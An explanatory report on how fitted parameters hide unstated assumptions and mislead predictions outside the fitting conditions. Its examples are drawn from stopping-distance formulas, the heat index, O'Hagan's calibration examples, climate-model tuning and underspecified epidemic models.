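# Legible Assumptions in Automatically Calibrated Models and Prediction Outside the Training Conditions

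## Models, fitted parameters and legible assumptions

A mathematical model is a set of equations or computational steps that turns known quantities into a prediction, such as tomorrow's rainfall from today's air pressure or the next word of a text from the words before it. Most models contain numbers that theory alone does not determine, so modellers choose them to make the output agree with observations. When an algorithm chooses them, the model can agree closely with the observations and still depend on assumptions about the world that nobody wrote down. These assumptions do little harm while conditions stay the same, but they may no longer hold when somebody uses the model in conditions that the observations did not cover. The problem arises both in scientific simulations with a handful of adjustable numbers and in neural networks with billions of them.

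### A model with two parameters

The stopping distance of a car makes a convenient example. The Highway Code, the official British rules for road users, gives learner drivers a table of distances: 23 metres at 30 mph, 96 metres at 70 mph. The mathematics magazine Chalkdust, in *Stopping distances in the Highway Code are wrong*, traced the table to a formula that works in feet, with the speed v in miles per hour:

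d = v + v²/20

The car covers the first part of the distance while the driver reacts and the second part while the brakes act. A more general version is d = a·v + b·v², where the numbers a and b are the parameters. The model structure is the form of the model before the parameters are given values. In a neural network, the architecture (the layout of layers and connections) plays the same role.

People can set parameters by hand. In the Highway Code's formula, a is 1 and b is 1/20, and Chalkdust worked out what those values imply. A car at v mph covers about 1.47·v feet each second, so a thinking distance of v feet means a reaction time of 1/1.47, or 0.68 seconds. During braking, friction slows the car at a rate μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The car's mass cancels out, and the braking distance is v²/(2μg) in consistent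 units. Setting b to 1/20 then corresponds to a μ of 0.68, which matches the reaction time figure only by coincidence. Chalkdust concluded that somebody apparently picked the reaction time to make the thinking distance in feet equal to the speed in mph.

Automatic calibration replaces the person with an algorithm, which needs data and a loss, a single number that measures how far the model's output is from the data. *Speed and Stopping Distances of Cars* in the R Documentation, a standard teaching data set, contains 50 pairs of speed and stopping distance from the 1920s. A common loss is the sum of the squared differences between predicted and recorded distances. For these 50 pairs, it is smallest at roughly a = 1.24 and b = 0.090. By Chalkdust's derivation, these values correspond to a reaction time of 0.84 seconds and a friction coefficient just under 0.4. The procedure only finds the pair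 of values with the smallest loss. It doesn't determine whether the low friction reflects the tyres, the brakes of the period or the way the distances were measured. Training a neural network is the same operation with far more parameters, which are adjusted in many small steps.

The 50 speeds run from 4 to 25 mph, so a prediction at 70 mph is an extrapolation, a prediction for inputs outside the range of the fitting data. The fitted curve gives about 530 feet at 70 mph, and the Highway Code's formula gives 315. Neither figure can be checked against the 1920s records, because they include no car near that speed.

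Inputs are in-distribution when they come from the same conditions as the fitting data and out-of-distribution when they come from different ones. Extrapolating beyond the fitted range is one way for inputs to be out-of-distribution, but it is not the only way. A car doing 15 mph on ice has a speed well inside the fitted range, yet it is out-of-distribution if the fitting data came from dry roads. The Highway Code's *Driving in adverse weather conditions* gives stopping distances of at least double the dry figure on wet roads and up to ten times that figure on ice. A formula that contains only speed gives the same stopping distance at a given speed on dry, wet and icy roads.

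The word "calibration" also has an unrelated meaning in forecasting. Forecasts have good probability calibration if events given a probability p happen a fraction p of the time. According to Chalkdust, it rains in the UK on 43% of days on average. A forecaster who announced a 43% chance of rain every day would have excellent probability calibration over the years, but the forecasts would not help anyone choose a dry day. Automatic calibration can produce a model with a small average error but badly wrong probabilities. Probability calibration also depends on the conditions, so a model with good probability calibration in one climate may not have it in another.

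### Where assumptions sit

In this report, an assumption is a claim about the world that must be at least roughly true for a model's predictions to be right. Assumptions enter a model at several points, and automatic calibration affects only some of them.

- The functional form. A braking term in v² follows from a constant deceleration. If the brakes fade as they heat up, the form is wrong whatever value b takes.
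- Variables left out. Oxfordshire County Council's *Cut your speed* prints the same distances as the Highway Code and adds that they depend on the driver's attention, the road surface, the weather and the vehicle, none of which appears in the formula. Leaving out the car's weight has a derivation behind it; leaving out the weather has none. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025), a paper on transparent modelling, observes that the choice of inputs often reflects a subjective judgement about what is relevant, measurable and available.
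- Relations taken as constant. The formula has one reaction time for everybody. According to the road-safety charity Brake, the official figure (0.67 seconds in its account) presumes an alert and unimpaired driver, whereas a literature review that Brake requested from the research body TRL arrived at an average of 1.5 seconds. The difference adds 11 metres at 30 mph.
- The error model, meaning the claim about how observations scatter around the prediction. Squared error gives a ten-foot miss at 5 mph the same weight as a ten-foot miss at 25 mph. It also treats a distance that is too short like one that is too long, although only the first puts a driver into the car ahead.
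- Penalties and priors. A prior is the plausibility that a modeller gives each hypothesis before seeing the data, and a penalty is an extra term in the loss that makes some parameter values costly. A penalty that pulls μ towards 0.7, the usual figure for dry asphalt, would write dry weather into the model even if half the records came from wet days.
- The search procedure. The two-parameter fit has one best answer, and any sound algorithm reaches it. A neural network has many settings with equally low loss, and the starting values and the size of the corrections help to decide which of them training reaches; the preference that results is part of the network's inductive bias.
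- The choice of data. Fifty cars from the 1920s stand in for cars in general.

The fit determined only the values of a and b. A person chose everything else, either deliberately or by accepting a software default. In a large network, the fit determines more, because the fitted numbers can themselves encode relations that no person chose, such as an association between a certain background in a photograph and a certain animal.

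### What makes an assumption legible

An assumption is legible when a competent person can find it, state it, and check it against a new situation before using the model there. The friction value in the stopping formula is legible because a school-leaver with some mechanics can find it by rearranging an equation, state it ("the tyres grip the road with a coefficient of about 0.68"), and check it by looking at the weather. Chalkdust gives 0.4 as a possible value once more than 0.2 millimetres of rain lies on the road, and 0.1 for worn-out tyres on a very wet day.

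Each step can fail separately. The friction value is easy to find in feet but harder to find in the metric table, because converting to metres hides the simple pattern that reveals the formula. Other assumptions are easy to state but impossible to check. "New cases will resemble old ones in the respects that matter" is true of any successful fitted model, but a user has nothing to examine until somebody names those respects.

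Legible assumptions can be false. The 0.68-second reaction time is highly legible but, according to Brake's figures, wrong for the average driver. People could object to it because they could find it.

Transparency and interpretability are easy to confuse with legibility. A trained model is transparent, in the narrow sense, if its developer has published the weights, which are the fitted numbers inside a network. It is interpretable if people can understand some of its workings. A model can have either property without having legible assumptions, and the reverse is also possible. Someone can understand every step of calculating v²/20 without knowing that 20 is the value for a dry road. If the developers of an image classifier that nobody can interpret record that every training picture came from one make of hospital scanner, another hospital can check whether that assumption holds for its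 own scanners without understanding the weights.

The last related concept is after-the-fact explanation, an account, produced once the model exists, of why it gave a particular output. Such an account can be fluent but wrong, because the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the output. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, contrasts these accounts with inherently interpretable models, where the explanation is faithful by construction because it is the model. Of the 43 researchers and practitioners in its survey, nine worked only with inherently interpretable models, and none of the nine used any after-the-fact method. This is consistent with the paper's account, though nine people is a small sample. Even a faithful explanation describes only what the model computes, so the user still has to work out what must be true of the world for that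 computation to give the right answer.

### Three hard cases

American forecasters use the heat index to express how hot humid air feels. In 1979 R. G. Steadman built a model of a walking human body and used it to compute a table of apparent temperatures. Rothfusz (1990), in *The Heat Index "Equation"*, fitted a polynomial to that table for the US National Weather Service. The polynomial takes temperature T and relative humidity R and contains nine fitted numbers, including 10.14333127 for R and −0.22475541 for the product TR. Anyone can evaluate it on a pocket calculator, but the individual coefficients have no physical meaning. At 100 °F and 55% humidity, the R term contributes +558 degrees and the TR term −1,236. The other terms offset most of this, and the total is 124 °F.

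The formula has two visible variables, but it also depends on assumed values for about twenty others. Rothfusz listed these assumptions, including a person 5 feet 7 inches tall and weighing 147 pounds, in long trousers and a short-sleeved shirt, walking at 3.1 mph in a 5-knot wind, whose sweat does not drip. The list can't be recovered from the coefficients. With Rothfusz's note, a forecaster can find and state most of the assumptions, and he encouraged forecasters to use the one about wind when they wrote public statements. Legibility should therefore be judged for the formula and its documentation together, since the formula alone is not legible.

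Even the documented version has a gap at the third step. Steadman's body model broke down in very hot and humid air (at 86 °F and 90% humidity, for example), because the water vapour pressure at the skin rose above its physical maximum. The Weather Service filled the gap by extrapolating the polynomial. Romps and Lu extended the body model to all conditions, partly by letting the sweat drip, and used the extended model in *Chronically underestimated* (2022) to recalculate past heat waves. For Midway airport in Chicago in July 1995, the polynomial gives 124 °F and the extended model 141 °F. The extended model's figure doesn't measure anyone's discomfort, but it implies blood flow to the skin 170% above normal, while the polynomial's figure implies 90%.

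The assumption about sweat had been in print since 1990, but Rothfusz's list gave no temperature and humidity at which it stops being true, so forecasters had nothing to compare with the day's readings. The Weather Prediction Center now warns in *The Heat Index Equation* that the regression is not valid beyond the range of Steadman's data. Romps and Lu nonetheless describe the extrapolated values as widely used in public warnings and research.

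A decision tree with thousands of branches is hard to read for a different reason. A decision tree reaches each prediction through a chain of yes-or-no tests, each usually on one variable. A reader can easily follow the chain behind a single prediction, even in a new situation. For example, the tree might predict 45 metres because the speed is above 20 mph, the road is wet and the tyres are worn. Some assumptions of the whole tree are also easy to find. A text search shows whether any test uses temperature. A standard regression tree has one fixed number at each endpoint, so a tree fitted to the 1920s cars would predict the same distance at 70 mph as at 25. But an assumption shared by many branches is too slow to find by reading. A tree with twelve levels of tests can have 4,096 endpoints, and a reader who spends a minute on each needs 68 hours and might still not notice that a few hundred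 of them share a dubious premise.

The network with open weights is the clearest failure of the three, at least at first. Its developer has published every number, and anyone with enough computing power can reproduce every output exactly. But none of the numbers has a label such as "dry road", and a relation that the network relies on may be spread over thousands of them, so an attempt to read its assumptions fails at the first step. Publishing the weights is still useful, because outsiders can experiment on the network and look for structure inside it. If the developer also documents a few assumptions, such as the date the training data end, those are legible from the start.

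### How practitioners handle assumptions

In these cases, making assumptions legible depends largely on documentation, and so on how the people who build models treat assumptions. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine-learning practitioners. They posted an open call in online communities, received 52 responses, and chose people with substantial project experience or close involvement in responsible-AI work. Seven were engineers, six were data scientists and five were managers; 18 lived in the Global North. In interviews of about an hour, participants described how they define, notice and deal with assumptions, then analysed aloud excerpts from the documentation of three large language models, PaLM 2, BLOOM and Llama 2. The researchers coded the transcripts using informal logic's notion of an assumption as a premise that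 supports a target, such as a decision or a conclusion.

Participants did not agree on what an assumption is. Some treated assumptions as givens that stand outside the work. One developer's most basic assumption was that numbers can model human behaviour; he said there would be no work to do without it. Mothilal and colleagues found that people often leave the target of such a premise unstated and seldom evaluate the premise itself. Others defined assumptions by their place in the work, as claims about data quality, model specification or business goals. These are easier to identify, and also easier to rationalise, since the step they belong to has to happen anyway.

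The finding most relevant to new conditions is that practitioners mostly looked for assumptions after something had surprised them. A technical lead described taking some things for granted, building the model, and examining its most influential inputs only when the results were better than expected. A lead data scientist said that inquiry tends to start when outcomes have unforeseen business consequences. One participant called this an "innocent until proven guilty mindset". This is a reasonable way to catch errors that show up in the data at hand, but an assumption that holds throughout the fitting data and fails under other conditions produces no surprise until the model is already in use under those conditions.

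Written records of assumptions were sparse. Some organisations required a section on assumptions and other practitioners put them in change logs, but neither practice included guidance on what to write. One technical lead admitted to reducing an assumption to a short declarative sentence and later forgetting what it meant. A data scientist said he reads the safety reports that accompany language models as mere "terms and conditions". Attempts to simplify also introduced new assumptions. One scientist saw that users took the difference between confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.97 seriously and replaced the scores with high, medium and low, but people then interpreted those labels in different ways.

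Mothilal and colleagues propose that practitioners write down the target beside each premise. Their worked example comes from a form on data collection in the PaLM 2 report, where "No" was the answer to a question about whether the developers had prioritised any subgroups of annotators, the people who label data. Taking inclusive hiring as the target, the researchers extract three unstated premises: that groups are equally represented by default, that doing nothing is better than the alternatives, and that hiring stays inclusive without intervention. A reader can dispute each of these premises, which is hardly possible with the one-word answer.

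The researchers did not seek a representative sample, and they concede that starting from the importance of assumptions may have encouraged participants to sound careful about them. If so, ordinary practice is probably less careful than the interviews suggest. The researchers did not follow any models into use, so they could not measure how often a missing record led to a failed prediction.

### Legible to whom

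The definition leaves open who counts as "a competent person", which matters because the people affected by a model's output could rarely rearrange its equations. Judson and Feigenbaum (2022), in *On Heuristic Models, Assumptions, and Parameters*, argue that lawyers and regulators tend to debate how computer scientists frame a problem and to miss the technical caveats on the solution. Their term "parameter" covers numbers that people set, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of the corrections during training. Machine-learning researchers call these numbers hyperparameters.

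Judson and Feigenbaum's leading example is the 2020 United States census. The Census Bureau protected individuals with differential privacy, a method that gives up some statistical accuracy for confidentiality. The parameter ε sets the balance between the two, and the Bureau chose 19.61. The tradeoff is easy to explain to a layperson, and Judson and Feigenbaum report that the loudest critics accepted it but objected to how much accuracy was lost. To debate that amount, people need to know what 19.61 means, and few of those counted in the census are in a position to know. Judson and Feigenbaum contrast this with a scheme for fair search rankings whose settings amount to a minimum and a maximum number of results from a given group among the first k. Choosing those limits is politically hard, but anyone can understand what they do.

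Obscurity is the first of six hazards that Judson and Feigenbaum describe. The other five are that mathematical notation can make a social choice look like a fact; that some caveats are too complex for outsiders even once they know where to look; that no purely technical test could show some settings to be wrong; that researchers earn little credit for studying such details; and that regulation that ignores these details is easy to defeat. Secrecy makes these hazards worse. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's architecture and hyperparameters when it released the model in 2023. Judson and Feigenbaum establish from cases that consequential caveats can escape notice, but they do not measure how common the hazards are.

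They also make the third step of legibility more precise by distinguishing separable assumptions from modelling assumptions. A separable assumption, such as that a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve or that an aircraft sensor measures correctly, can be justified on its own terms, wherever people rely on it. A modelling assumption, such as that a data set is sufficient to represent an environment, is valid only for a particular use, so nobody can establish it once and for all. Cryptography shows how scrutiny can expose a false separable assumption. Rainbow, a candidate in the US government's competition for encryption standards that resist quantum computers, rested on an assumption that its designers had stated exactly. Rival researchers attacked it for several rounds until one of them broke the scheme in about 53 hours on a laptop, before it could become a standard. The assumptions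 that decide whether a fitted model works in a new place are mostly modelling assumptions, and people have to scrutinise those again for every new place.

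## How fitted parameters absorb a false assumption

A false modelling assumption rarely causes a bad fit, because the calibration algorithm sets the parameters to whatever values best compensate for it over the fitting data. This happens even in a model with one parameter.

### The simple machine

O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, describes an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work y. The modeller assumes that the work is proportional to the effort:

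y = bx

The parameter b is the rate at which the machine would convert effort into work without losses, and its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and the loss grows with the effort:

y = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The two formulas agree at very low effort, so 0.65, the slope of the real curve at the origin, counts as the true value of b. At higher effort, no single value of b is right everywhere, because a straight line can't match a curve.

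Suppose the modeller measures the machine at efforts from 0.1 to 4 and fits b by least squares. With unlimited data, b converges to 0.565. This is the true conversion rate, 0.65, times the average of the friction factor 1/(1 + 0.05x) over the measured range, weighted by x². That average is about 0.87, so the fitted b includes a typical friction loss of 13%.

| Effort x | Real output | Fitted model, 0.565x | Error of fitted model | Model with true b, 0.65x |
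|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.619 | 0.565 | −0.054 (−9%) | 0.650 |
| 4 | 2.167 | 2.260 | +0.093 (+4%) | 2.600 |
| 6 | 3.000 | 3.390 | +0.390 (+13%) | 3.900 |
| 20 | 6.500 | 11.300 | +4.800 (+74%) | 13.000 |

The fitted line is never off by more than 0.1 within the measured range, and it is exact near x = 3. Outside the range, the error grows steadily. At an effort of 23, the line passes 13, which the real output can never reach at any effort.

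The last column shows that the true b predicts worse than the fitted one at every listed effort except 1. The algorithm worked as intended, since a wrong b partly corrects for a wrong equation. Knowing the true conversion rate would not have fixed the prediction at x = 20, because that required knowing about the friction.

More measurements don't correct the estimate. From 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, O'Hagan obtained an estimate of 0.562 with a standard deviation of 0.029, which puts the true value three standard deviations away. From 91 measurements he obtained 0.571 with a standard deviation of 0.012, which puts it more than six away. The estimate also depends on the range of efforts measured. With unlimited data, b settles at 0.605 for efforts from 0.1 to 2 and at 0.529 for efforts from 2 to 6. One sample of 31 measurements from the lowest range gave 0.656, very close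 to the true value, by luck; 91 measurements from the same range gave 0.611.

*General Bayesian L² calibration of mathematical models* (2021) describes the aim of calibration as finding values that bring the model close to the physical system, because no values make the two equal for all inputs. By that standard, 0.565 is a good answer for efforts between 0.1 and 4. But it depends on both the machine and the measured range, so a user who takes it for a property of the machine alone will use it for efforts where it doesn't apply.

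### Heating and cooling

In O'Hagan's second example, an object placed in a hot medium warms up, then cools as the medium cools. The model for its temperature at time t is

T = θ₁ · t · exp(−θ₂t)

where θ₁ is the initial heating rate and θ₂ controls the cooling. The real temperature follows a different curve, 10t(1 + t²/10)^(−1.5). The modeller wants to know when the temperature peaks and how high it gets. In the model the peak comes at t = 1/θ₂, with a height of θ₁/(e·θ₂), where e is about 2.718. O'Hagan fitted the model to 91 observations from each of three periods.

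| Period of the fitting data | Initial heating rate | Time of peak | Height of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 | 5.00 | 19.42 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 | 3.61 | 14.75 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 | 2.52 | 11.85 |
| True values | 10 | 2.24 | 12.17 |

The fit to the earliest data puts the peak more than twice as late as the true one and 60% too high, because the model assumes the wrong form of cooling. It assumes that the temperature divided by t falls at a constant percentage rate from the start, but the real ratio hardly falls at first and falls faster as the peak approaches. The early data therefore show little cooling, so the fitted cooling rate is slow, which produces a late, high peak. The standard deviation of the estimated peak time is only 0.47, so the modeller would have no warning that the estimate is off by 2.76.

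The fit to the data from 0.4 to 4, which include the peak, gets the peak nearly right. But its initial heating rate is 28% too high, the worst of the three fits. A modeller who judged the fit by the peak would have good reason to trust it, and would then be wrong about the object's physical properties. O'Hagan thinks all models have this problem, and that it is just harder to see what is going wrong in complex ones.

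### Model discrepancy

The standard statistical remedy adds a term for the error of the model itself. Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed it in 2001 to replace what they called ad hoc fitting, and tried it on data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Russia. In its simplest form, each observation z is a sum of three parts:

z = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here θ stands for the parameters and δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the gap between reality and the model's output at the true parameter values. Averaging repeated measurements at a given x reduces the noise, which varies between measurements, but not the discrepancy, which stays the same. In the simple machine, δ(x) is the work lost to friction.

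Nobody knows δ in advance, so Kennedy and O'Hagan represented it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The modeller chooses how large and how smooth the curve is likely to be, and each observation narrows the range of likely values near it. Their process had a mean of zero, so positive and negative discrepancies were equally likely before any data arrived.

O'Hagan reports that adding this term to the model of the simple machine makes the range of plausible values for b much wider. The range no longer shrinks onto a wrong number as data accumulate, but it still misses the true value of 0.65. This is because, for any b, some discrepancy makes the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy match reality perfectly. At x = 4 the real output is 2.167, so the discrepancy must be −0.433 if b = 0.65, −0.093 if b = 0.565, and +0.967 if b = 0.3. Observations reveal only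 the sum, so even an unlimited number of them could not separate the model's output from the discrepancy.

Predicting inside the measured range requires only the sum of bx and the discrepancy, so predictions there improve with more data, as O'Hagan shows at x = 1.5. Extra measurements between 0 and 4 don't improve the prediction at x = 6, because they carry no information about the discrepancy beyond 4. The prediction at x = 6 is still acceptable, with a wide interval around it, but predictions get worse at larger x. Far from the data, the Gaussian process returns to its mean of zero, and the prediction reverts to the inaccurate straight line bx.

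Separating b from δ requires knowledge from outside the data. O'Hagan required the discrepancy in the simple machine to be zero at zero effort, to have zero slope there, and to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. The condition on the slope at zero does most to identify b. Since δ(x) is reality minus bx, its slope at the origin is 0.65 − b, which is zero only if b is 0.65. The modeller still has to estimate the real curve's slope near the origin from noisy data, but can no longer choose a discrepancy that compensates for a wrong b. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) recovered the true value only with realistic priors of this kind, and they argue on theoretical grounds that this is typical of science-based models.

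The conditions amount to assuming that friction causes no loss at zero effort and a greater loss as effort rises. An engineer can find that assumption, dispute it and check it against another machine, so the remedy works by making legible something that y = bx left out. It helps less with extrapolation, because the conditions stop at an effort of 1.5 and don't determine how fast the loss grows near 20. O'Hagan calls supplying good prior knowledge outside the range of the data "seriously challenging".

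Some of that knowledge can come from experiments on the model. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, distinguish internal discrepancy, which a modeller can estimate by running altered versions of the simulator, from external discrepancy, which can't be estimated this way. To estimate internal discrepancy, the modeller lists simplifications, such as holding constant a quantity that drifts over time or using one setting for several age groups. The modeller then decides how much each could plausibly vary, reruns the simulator many times with random variations of that size, and records how far the outputs shift and spread. An experiment that let b drift with effort would at least show how strongly the prediction at x = 20 depends on a constant b.

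External discrepancy covers processes that the modeller knows are missing and those that nobody has thought of. To assess it, Goldstein and colleagues suggest imagining a better model that nobody has built and judging how it would differ from the present one. In their simplest case, if the modeller only adds a fixed margin of error to the output, that margin is as wide at x = 20 as at x = 4. If the modeller is instead unsure about the slope of the improved model, the margin widens in proportion to x, so it is five times as wide at 20 as at 4. Even that margin would grow too slowly for the simple machine, where the error of the fitted line grows about fiftyfold between those two efforts. Goldstein and colleagues still regard the crude fixed margin as far better than ignoring discrepancy, which they say leads to overconfident predictions and the rejection of useful models.

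### Misspecified models and the Lucas critique

These errors come from misspecification, which means that no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true relationship. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model with too much freedom for the amount of data follows the noise. Overfitting fades as data accumulate, but misspecification error remains because the best-fitting parameters differ from one situation to another. Steinhardt's example is a line fitted to a quadratic curve. For y = x², the least-squares slope is 1 if the data cover x from 0 to 1, and 3 if they cover 1 to 2. Each slope is correct for its own range, so more data from either range would not remove the difference.

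A reader of Steinhardt's post objected that a capable learning system wouldn't keep fitting a line to obviously curved data, but would try other forms and soon find the quadratic. This is true when the curvature is visible in the data. For the simple machine, however, O'Hagan notes that it takes a lot of data to see any bend in the real curve. A more flexible model also replaces one difficulty with another, because several curves can fit equally well inside the range of the data and diverge outside it.

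In economics a well-known version of the problem bears the name of Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that fitted economic relations shift when policy changes. The relations depend on how people behave under the policy in force, and people adjust when the policy does. For a simplified example, suppose that each percentage point of unexpected inflation lowers unemployment by half a point relative to its normal level. For years inflation averages 2%, and everyone expects 2%. An economist who fits a line to those years finds

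unemployment gap = 1 − 0.5 × inflation

The 1 in this equation is half of the expected 2%, so the fitted constant includes the expectation without showing it. A government that relied on the equation could raise inflation permanently to 6% and hope for unemployment two points below normal. Once people expect 6%, that rate no longer surprises them, so unemployment returns to normal and the constant that fits the new data is 3. Here the policy chosen with the model's help changes the conditions under which the model was fitted, whereas the user of the simple machine happens to move outside them.

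Economists can respond by modelling the preferences behind the behaviour, hoping that preferences stay fixed when policy changes. Steinhardt warns that naming a variable "utility" doesn't mean it measures utility. In his example, a model infers how much consumers value various drinks from what they buy. People prefer cold drinks on warm days, but the model has no weather data. The fitting procedure may attribute the effect of the weather to a recorded variable that happens to vary with temperature, or make consumers' preferences look weaker and more random than they are. The model could still predict purchases well under familiar conditions. Steinhardt is concerned with AI systems that infer what people want from what they do, such as a self-driving car that learns values from an expert driver. In these systems, the inferred values matter more than the prediction of the next action.

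He proposes that parameter values are good if they predict well across many different situations, including hypothetical ones. He concedes that it is unclear how to train a model for this, since nobody observes the hypothetical situations.

### Tuning by hand and by algorithm

Someone who adjusts a parameter by hand can notice that its value makes no sense. In *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning*, Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues (2017) name two warning signs: the best value lies outside the range that theory or measurement allows, or different situations need different values. The simple machine shows both. An engineer who knew from the design that a frictionless version converts at 0.65 would ask why the fitted value was only 0.565, and anyone who fitted the three ranges separately would see b fall from 0.605 to 0.529.

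An optimiser returns the fitted value, the remaining loss and perhaps a standard deviation, none of which shows that 0.565 is odd. A programmer can add both checks by setting limits on b and refitting on parts of the data, but someone has to supply the limits. For the heat index polynomial or the weights of a neural network, nobody knows independently what value would be sensible, so the first warning sign is unavailable whether a person or a program does the fitting.

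Hand tuning also has a poor record, and climate modellers have described it frankly. A global climate model calculates air and ocean movements on a grid with cells typically 25 to 300 kilometres wide. Clouds are smaller than that, so the model represents them with approximate formulas. Observations constrain the parameters of these formulas only weakly. In a 2014 survey by Hourdin and colleagues, 22 of 23 modelling centres said they adjusted parameters to obtain desired properties, and 70% rated the balance between incoming and outgoing energy as a decisive target. The respondents were attending a meeting on tuning, so they may not be typical.

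Modellers have wide latitude in adjusting clouds. Clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, but this figure is uncertain by several watts, and a one-watt change in the energy balance moves the simulated global temperature by about 0.5 to 1.5 °C. One common adjustment changes how fast ice crystals fall. Faster crystals leave less ice cloud, so the Earth absorbs more sunlight and also loses more heat to space. A modeller can therefore reach the right balance by adjusting clouds even if the error lies elsewhere. Saravanan (2021) compares the practice to the construction of the Leaning Tower of Pisa, where builders' corrections had unexpected effects that needed further corrections.

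The climate model CM3, from the American laboratory GFDL, simulated too little warming over the twentieth century because airborne particles in the model strongly cooled the planet through their effect on clouds. After settling on the final version, its developers found that lowering the droplet size at which cloud water turns to rain made the warming more realistic, but the size required was smaller than observations support. An expert can recognize this problem, but an algorithm that scored only the temperature record would have rated the altered model higher.

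Other compensating errors leave no implausible value behind. Hourdin and colleagues give an approximate formula for the warming ΔT under a gradually increasing forcing F, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and particles trap or reflect:

ΔT ≈ F / (κ − λ)

Here κ measures how readily the deep ocean takes up heat, and λ is a negative number that is closer to zero in models that are more sensitive to forcing. A modest forcing in a sensitive model and a large forcing in an insensitive one can give the same past warming. Suppose κ is 0.8 in both models and λ is −0.8 in the sensitive model and −1.6 in the other, values well inside the range among climate models. Forcings of 1.36 and 2.04 watts per square metre then both give 0.85 °C of warming. Although the two models agree on the past, under a future forcing of 4 watts per square metre the sensitive one warms by 2.5 °C and the other by 1.7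 °C, a difference of almost half.

In 2007 Kiehl found such a pattern in a group of climate models, where the more sensitive ones tended to have a smaller total forcing. Hourdin and colleagues treat this as a hint that some teams had tuned to the observed warming, deliberately or not. They add that other explanations exist and that the pattern was less clear in the next generation of models. A team can tune this way without meaning to if it stops changing a sensitive parameter once the match looks good. The centres disagree on whether tuning to the observed warming is legitimate, with 35% rating twentieth-century warming very important or decisive as a target and 30% not considering it at all.

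Compensation also makes models harder to repair. When one part of a model offsets an error in another, replacing the faulty part with a better one can worsen the overall score, and the stronger the earlier tuning, the harder it is to show that the replacement helps. Poor records add to the difficulty. In its fifth phase, the international comparison project that supplied much of the evidence for UN climate assessments did not require teams to document their tuning strategy, and *The development of coupled climate models*, a conference abstract, describes the process as neither documented nor reproducible. Hourdin and colleagues asked teams to record, among other things, whenever they had to push a parameter to its limits to solve a problem. A later user would want this information before applying the model to a different climate.

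Tuning algorithms can vary many parameters together, and they require modellers to state their priorities as numbers, which makes the tuning easier to repeat. Hourdin and colleagues nonetheless think blind trust in an automatic tool may be riskier than hand tuning, because it excludes the part of expert judgement that nobody can express as a formula. They point to history matching as a compromise. This method discards parameter values whose results are unacceptable after allowing for errors in the observations and the model, and keeps all the rest instead of searching for the single best values.

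Some scientists reject tuning altogether. In 1997 Randall and Wielicki called it "bad empiricism with a bag over its head" and wanted modellers to measure each parameter before running the model. The philosophers Epstein and Forber (2012), in *The Perils of Tweaking*, consider this an overreaction, but they identify two risks in simulations that produce large-scale behaviour from many small parts. The risk of overfitting grows with the number of adjustable parameters. The modeller may also build the large-scale result into the parts, so that the simulation no longer explains it.

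Their example of the second risk is a simulated school of ten million herring. In the first version, each fish turns back when it senses a threat, so the whole school reverses, but real schools split in two around a predator. The modeller therefore makes every fish in the left half turn left and every fish in the right half turn right. The output now matches the sonar data, but the modeller put the split in by hand, so the match is no reason to trust the simulation when a predator attacks one flank. Epstein and Forber argue that simplifying the model by making the individuals more alike reduces overfitting but increases this second risk.

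They contrast it with the van der Waals equation, which corrects the ideal gas law with two parameters, one for the volume of the particles and one for the attraction between them. In the nineteenth century nobody could measure either directly, so physicists calculated both from the behaviour of whole gases, much as a modeller tunes a simulation. Later researchers estimated the same quantities in other ways, including X-ray measurements of the spacing between atoms, and refined the values. The equivalent check on the herring would be to watch whether individual fish have a fixed habit of turning left or right.

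## How training chooses among models that fit equally well

The models of the simple machine and the heated object went wrong because no parameter values could make their equations true. Data can also leave parameters undecided when the equations are exactly right. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, demonstrate this with a textbook model of an epidemic. The model divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who have it and R who have recovered. Its two parameters are β, the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on, and D, the average number of days that person stays infectious. The number of infected people changes at the rate

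dI/dt = β · (S/N) · I − I/D

In the first weeks S/N is close to 1, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D. Case counts from those weeks determine this difference but give almost no information about β and D separately. The later course of the epidemic depends on the product r = βD, the number of people one infected person infects at the start. In this model the largest share of the population infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln r)/r.

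| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth rate, β − 1/D | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4% |

All three pairs give an epidemic that doubles every three and a half days, so they fit the early counts equally well, but their peaks differ by a factor of 70. D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the model itself, so forecast errors could not come from the equations. They then fitted β and D by gradient descent, an algorithm that lowers the loss in many small steps, and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

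This is underspecification, in which many different fitted models score equally well on the available data. Like O'Hagan's conditions on friction, the remedy in epidemiology brings in knowledge from outside the data. Studies of patients constrain D, and surveys of who meets whom constrain β.

### Equifinality

Hydrologists have called this problem equifinality since the early 1990s. Their models calculate river flow from rainfall by tracking water stored in soil, groundwater and snow, and each store has its own parameters. *Beware of complexity bias* (2026) traces the idea to two 1992 papers, by Beven and Binley and by Duan and colleagues, which noted that many sets of parameter values reach similar calibration scores. *Integrated sensitivity analysis of a macroscale hydrologic model* (2020) compares randomly chosen parameter sets with a calibrated model of rivers in northern Spain. In some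 catchments, more than 3,000 sets beat the calibrated model or scored within 0.05 of it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the recorded flow and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

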